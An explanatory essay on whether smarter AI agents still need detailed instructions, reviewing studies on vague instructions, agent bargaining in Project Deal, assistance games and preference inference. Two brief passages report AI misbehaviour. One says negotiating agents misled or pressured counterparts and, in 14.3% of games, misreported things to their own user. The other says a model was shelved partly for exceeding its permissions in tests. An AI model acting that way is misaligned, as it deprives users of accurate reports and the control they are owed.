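If models' ability to infer intent were making instructions unnecessary, newer models' performance should drop less when an instruction becomes vague. AM-Bench found little evidence of this, since the models that did best with full instructions did worst with incomplete ones. A puzzle experiment directly compares successive models from one developer.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a game in which a person sees a pattern of four blocks and tells an AI model which pieces to place. The model sees 24 pieces, many of them similar, but doesn't see the pattern. The researchers rewrote the instructions at four levels, from more detail than necessary to very vague, and gave them to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Across the three models, the error rate rose from 0% with the most detailed instructions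 to 77% with the vaguest.

The newer models responded to vaguer instructions mainly by placing fewer pieces. Each time the instructions became one step vaguer, the share on which these models placed a piece fell by about 24 percentage points, compared with 9 for GPT-4.1. Leaving a piece unplaced is safer than guessing, but the person still has to explain which piece she means. Requests for clarification did not rise consistently from one model to the next. When given the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 requested clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%.

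All three models had more trouble when the instruction was clear but the available pieces looked alike. Their accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points at each step from distinct to similar pieces, but they usually settled on one of the similar pieces and their stated uncertainty hardly rose. The owner could cause the same mistake by writing "give Marsh another month" without knowing that her ledger also lists a Marsh Roofing. The instruction seems complete to her because she has only one Marsh in mind.

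People also struggle to notice when a model has guessed wrong. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded moves to 210 people and asked whether they would accept them.

| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's usual message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with warnings on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
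| The description, with warnings based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the usual message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The warnings in the third row helped a lot, but the researchers had placed them using the correct answers, which nobody has in real work. Warnings based on the model's own uncertainty made people reject many correct moves. Describing the chosen piece needs no special knowledge. If the agent writes "I gave Marsh Roofing until 30 November", the owner can see the mistake, which would not be visible in "I have updated Marsh as you asked".

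A model may also work out what a person wants without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that the internal activity of language models often showed whether a user wanted something recognised or evaluated, even when the wording gave little clue. Yet one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, followed the wish for recognition in only 65% of 60 cases, rising to 98% when the researchers adjusted its internal activity towards that intent. Two other models showed a similar gap, while three already followed the intent most of the time. Better training may therefore fix some failures that look like poor inference, without longer instructions.

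Other gaps need information from the person. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested whether models could identify a person's true goals in planning problems when given only some of them. In some cases, the models' results improved greatly when their questions were answered. However, a language model played the person, and its replies were sometimes unhelpful, such as a bare yes or no.

### When the model mattered more than the instructions

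The clearest evidence against the value of instructions comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (Troy, Shields, Bradwell and McCrory, 2026). In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how the agent should negotiate. The agents then bargained with one another without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

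The researchers ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. In two of the runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also compared people who had asked for aggressive bargaining with those who had not.

| | Estimated effect | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, deals completed | 2.07 more per person | Very unlikely |
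| Stronger model, selling price | $2.68 higher | Unlikely |
| Stronger model, buying price | $2.45 lower | Unlikely |
| Aggressive instructions, chance of a sale | 5.2 points higher | Yes |
| Aggressive instructions, selling price | About $1 higher, allowing for asking prices | Yes |
| Aggressive instructions, buying price | $0.56 higher | Yes |

The stronger model's advantage was worth having, since the average price was about $20. But people barely noticed it. They rated both models' deals as almost equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

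Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions in Project Deal, and acknowledges some tension with the findings of Imas, Lee and Misra. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Project Deal tested only one feature of the instructions, how aggressively people asked their agents to bargain. Claude interviewed everyone about their prices and wishes, which probably removed much of the difference between people who would have written full instructions and people who would have forgotten half the details. Imas and colleagues had people write their own instructions, so differences in machine fluency could affect the results.

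The prices people gave mattered more than the tone they requested. Before the adjustment in the table, items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, almost entirely because those sellers had asked for about $26 more on average. This was not a controlled test, since people chose both their prices and their style, but it suggests that giving an agent a figure has more effect than telling it to be tough.

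One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent had inferred his taste extremely well but had no information about what he owned. A better model might infer people's tastes even more accurately, but without that information it could still make the same purchase.

Other bargaining experiments give mixed evidence about how much a person should contribute. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three with help from an AI model. The model could suggest offers, comment on the player's own offers, or play the turn itself. Only the version that played for people significantly increased the group's total gains, although 44% of participants preferred the version that suggested offers and 19% preferred the one that played for them. People tended to change or ignore the AI's suggestions, and their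 own offers created less value. But the game fixed what every chip was worth to each player, so players had no unstated preferences that the model could miss.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that an active user could still help an agent, even compared with an agent that had a complete description of her preferences. In 11,200 simulated negotiations, another language model played the user. When the agent could consult this user and needed her consent to a deal, payouts rose by an average of 13.7%. Consulting her only at the start raised them by 7.0%, and a user who only said things like "I'll leave it to you" made no difference. The gain was 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, which could easily be chance. These results fit the idea that better models need less guidance, but two models cannot establish a trend.

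When the user was involved, the agents misled or pressured the other side about twice as often, and in 14.3% of games they misreported something to their own user or pressured the user without good reason. Pan and colleagues found no link between this conduct and higher payouts.

### A machine that does not assume it knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, mathematically models what a perfect assistant would do if it knew that it didn't know its principal's goal. The model is now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine starts with a range of possibilities and updates how likely it considers each one as it watches what the person says and does.

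Suppose a customer offers to pay 80% of his bill today if the owner writes off the rest. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that accepting would gain the owner £500, because she needs cash, and a 40% chance that it would cost her £1,000, because other customers would demand the same. If the agent accepts, her expected result is 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 1,000, or a loss of £100, and if it refuses, she gains nothing. If the agent lets her decide, she accepts only when the deal is good for her, so her expected result is 0.6 × 500, or £300, less the cost of interrupting her.

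If the agent were 95% sure the deal was good for her, asking would be worth at most £50 more than accepting. An assistance game therefore supports the prediction that better inference reduces the work of instructing an agent.

But the principal's skill still has value under the theory. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues showed that a person may teach the machine less by doing the task as well as she can than by choosing informative actions, as the owner did with her three contrasting letters. Nobody has fully worked out, either, how to give ordinary agents the starting range of possibilities or the rule for interpreting what people do.

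### Why watching someone is not enough

That rule matters because a person's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it. For example, the owner has never chased her friend's debt, and at least three explanations fit her records.

| What she wants | How she acts on her wishes | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| To spare her friend | She does what she wants | No reminder |
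| To be paid | She puts off awkward letters | No reminder |
| To be paid as soon as possible | She does the opposite of what she wants | No reminder |

The last explanation is absurd, but the records alone do not rule it out. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this point in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe behaviour as the result of a reward, which represents a person's wishes, and a planner, which turns those wishes into actions. Any behaviour can be explained by a perfectly rational planner and a reward for doing exactly what the person did. It can also be explained by a planner that always seeks the lowest reward, paired with the negative of that first reward, or by a planner that ignores rewards and produces the behaviour regardless.

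More observations do not help, because the pairs predict the same actions in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation also fails, since the absurd pairs are about as simple as any others and can be simpler than the one people would consider right. A machine needs some further assumption about how people's actions relate to their wishes.

People make such assumptions all the time, and language models have presumably picked up many of them from text. An agent would never seriously consider that the owner does the opposite of what she wants. The proof therefore does not imply that agents will guess badly in ordinary cases. It matters more for choosing between the first two explanations, which are both plausible. The owner can settle that choice by writing "I have put this off for too long, so please include him." The agent must still assume that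 she means what she writes, but that is much safer than anything it could infer from an unsent reminder.

### What memory and office records add

Many assistants can now store facts from earlier conversations, and businesses can connect agents to their email, calendars and customer records. Both give the agent access to some facts that were previously private. If the owner's telephone system produced a written record of each call, the agent might discover that she had promised Marsh Joinery an extra month. In the calculation with two writers, its chance of knowing about the promise might rise from 10% to 95%, and the unskilled writer's omission would do much less harm.

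Memory should save the most effort on repeated work. If the agent stores the correction that the owner's ledger runs two days behind and applies it next month, she needs to explain it only once. So her instructions will remain more valuable for a new kind of job than for one she has already assigned many times.

Stored facts can also mislead. Marsh Joinery's extension ends on 30 November, and an agent that remembered the promise without the date might keep excusing the customer after that. Records also mix decisions with accidents, such as the ten-day deadline in the owner's December letters, and they cannot show a change of plan she has told no one about.

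Connecting more records to the agent also gives it more to expose or misuse. The owner may accept that risk for her sales emails but not for her private messages or her staff's medical notes. The agent will then lack the facts she has withheld, and she must decide which of them it needs for each job.

Going through her finished instruction line by line shows what a better agent with wider access might make unnecessary.

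| Line | Could she leave it out? |
|---|---|
| Draft one reminder per customer | Probably, since most businesses would want this |
| Go by the bank records if they differ | Perhaps, if the agent compares both records over several weeks |
| Marsh Joinery has until 30 November | Only if the agent can find a record of the promise |
| Keeping regular customers matters more than quick payment | Not safely, because her priorities may change |
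| You may offer up to 21 extra days | No, because past offers do not give the agent permission to make new ones |
| Do not mention legal action | No, because a wrong guess could do serious harm |

### What developers tell models about unstated wishes

Developers want models to fill some gaps in a request and leave others alone. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes what a person asks for from their deeper aims and unstated standards. It tells Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its argument changed. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them.

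OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, likewise tells them to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its words. A 2025 version adds that agents should stay within a scope agreed with the user, including acceptable side effects, and check with the user when necessary.

Under rules like these, an agent that follows up on unpaid invoices and notices a wrong order number should tell the owner. It has less justification for correcting the error in her accounts itself, even if she would probably approve. Because the rules let an agent infer ordinary standards more freely than permission to act, the owner has a reason to keep stating which decisions the agent may make.

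Published rules describe what developers are aiming for, and models do not always comply. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it exceeded its permissions in tests. The rules can also conflict, since an agent that helps with a person's deeper aims has to go somewhat beyond her words. Until agents handle that conflict reliably, it remains useful to state what they may or may not do, even when a good colleague would not need to be told.

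### Pay and job postings

There is little evidence that employers pay more for this skill. When ChatGPT became popular, some companies advertised for "prompt engineers", but the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that the role had largely failed to become a common job. This does not show that the skill had lost its value. Employers may have decided that models no longer needed special wording, or they may have expected ordinary staff to write their own prompts, just as they expect them to use spreadsheets.

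Job advertisements for managers of AI agents would be just as hard to interpret. These jobs can combine programming, security, knowledge of the business and responsibility for results, so a high salary would not show how much employers pay for skill at instructing agents. A better study would measure how well people with similar experience and jobs instruct agents, and compare their pay over several years.

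The bargaining experiments measure the monetary value of good instructions, but only under their own rules. Nearly half of the participants in Project Deal said they would pay for an agent like theirs, which shows some demand for the service but doesn't show demand for skill in briefing it. The owner therefore has no reliable market wage she can use to judge what the assistant's course is worth. She can instead record how long he spends on each instruction and correction, and repeat a few of the same jobs with fewer instructions whenever she changes models.
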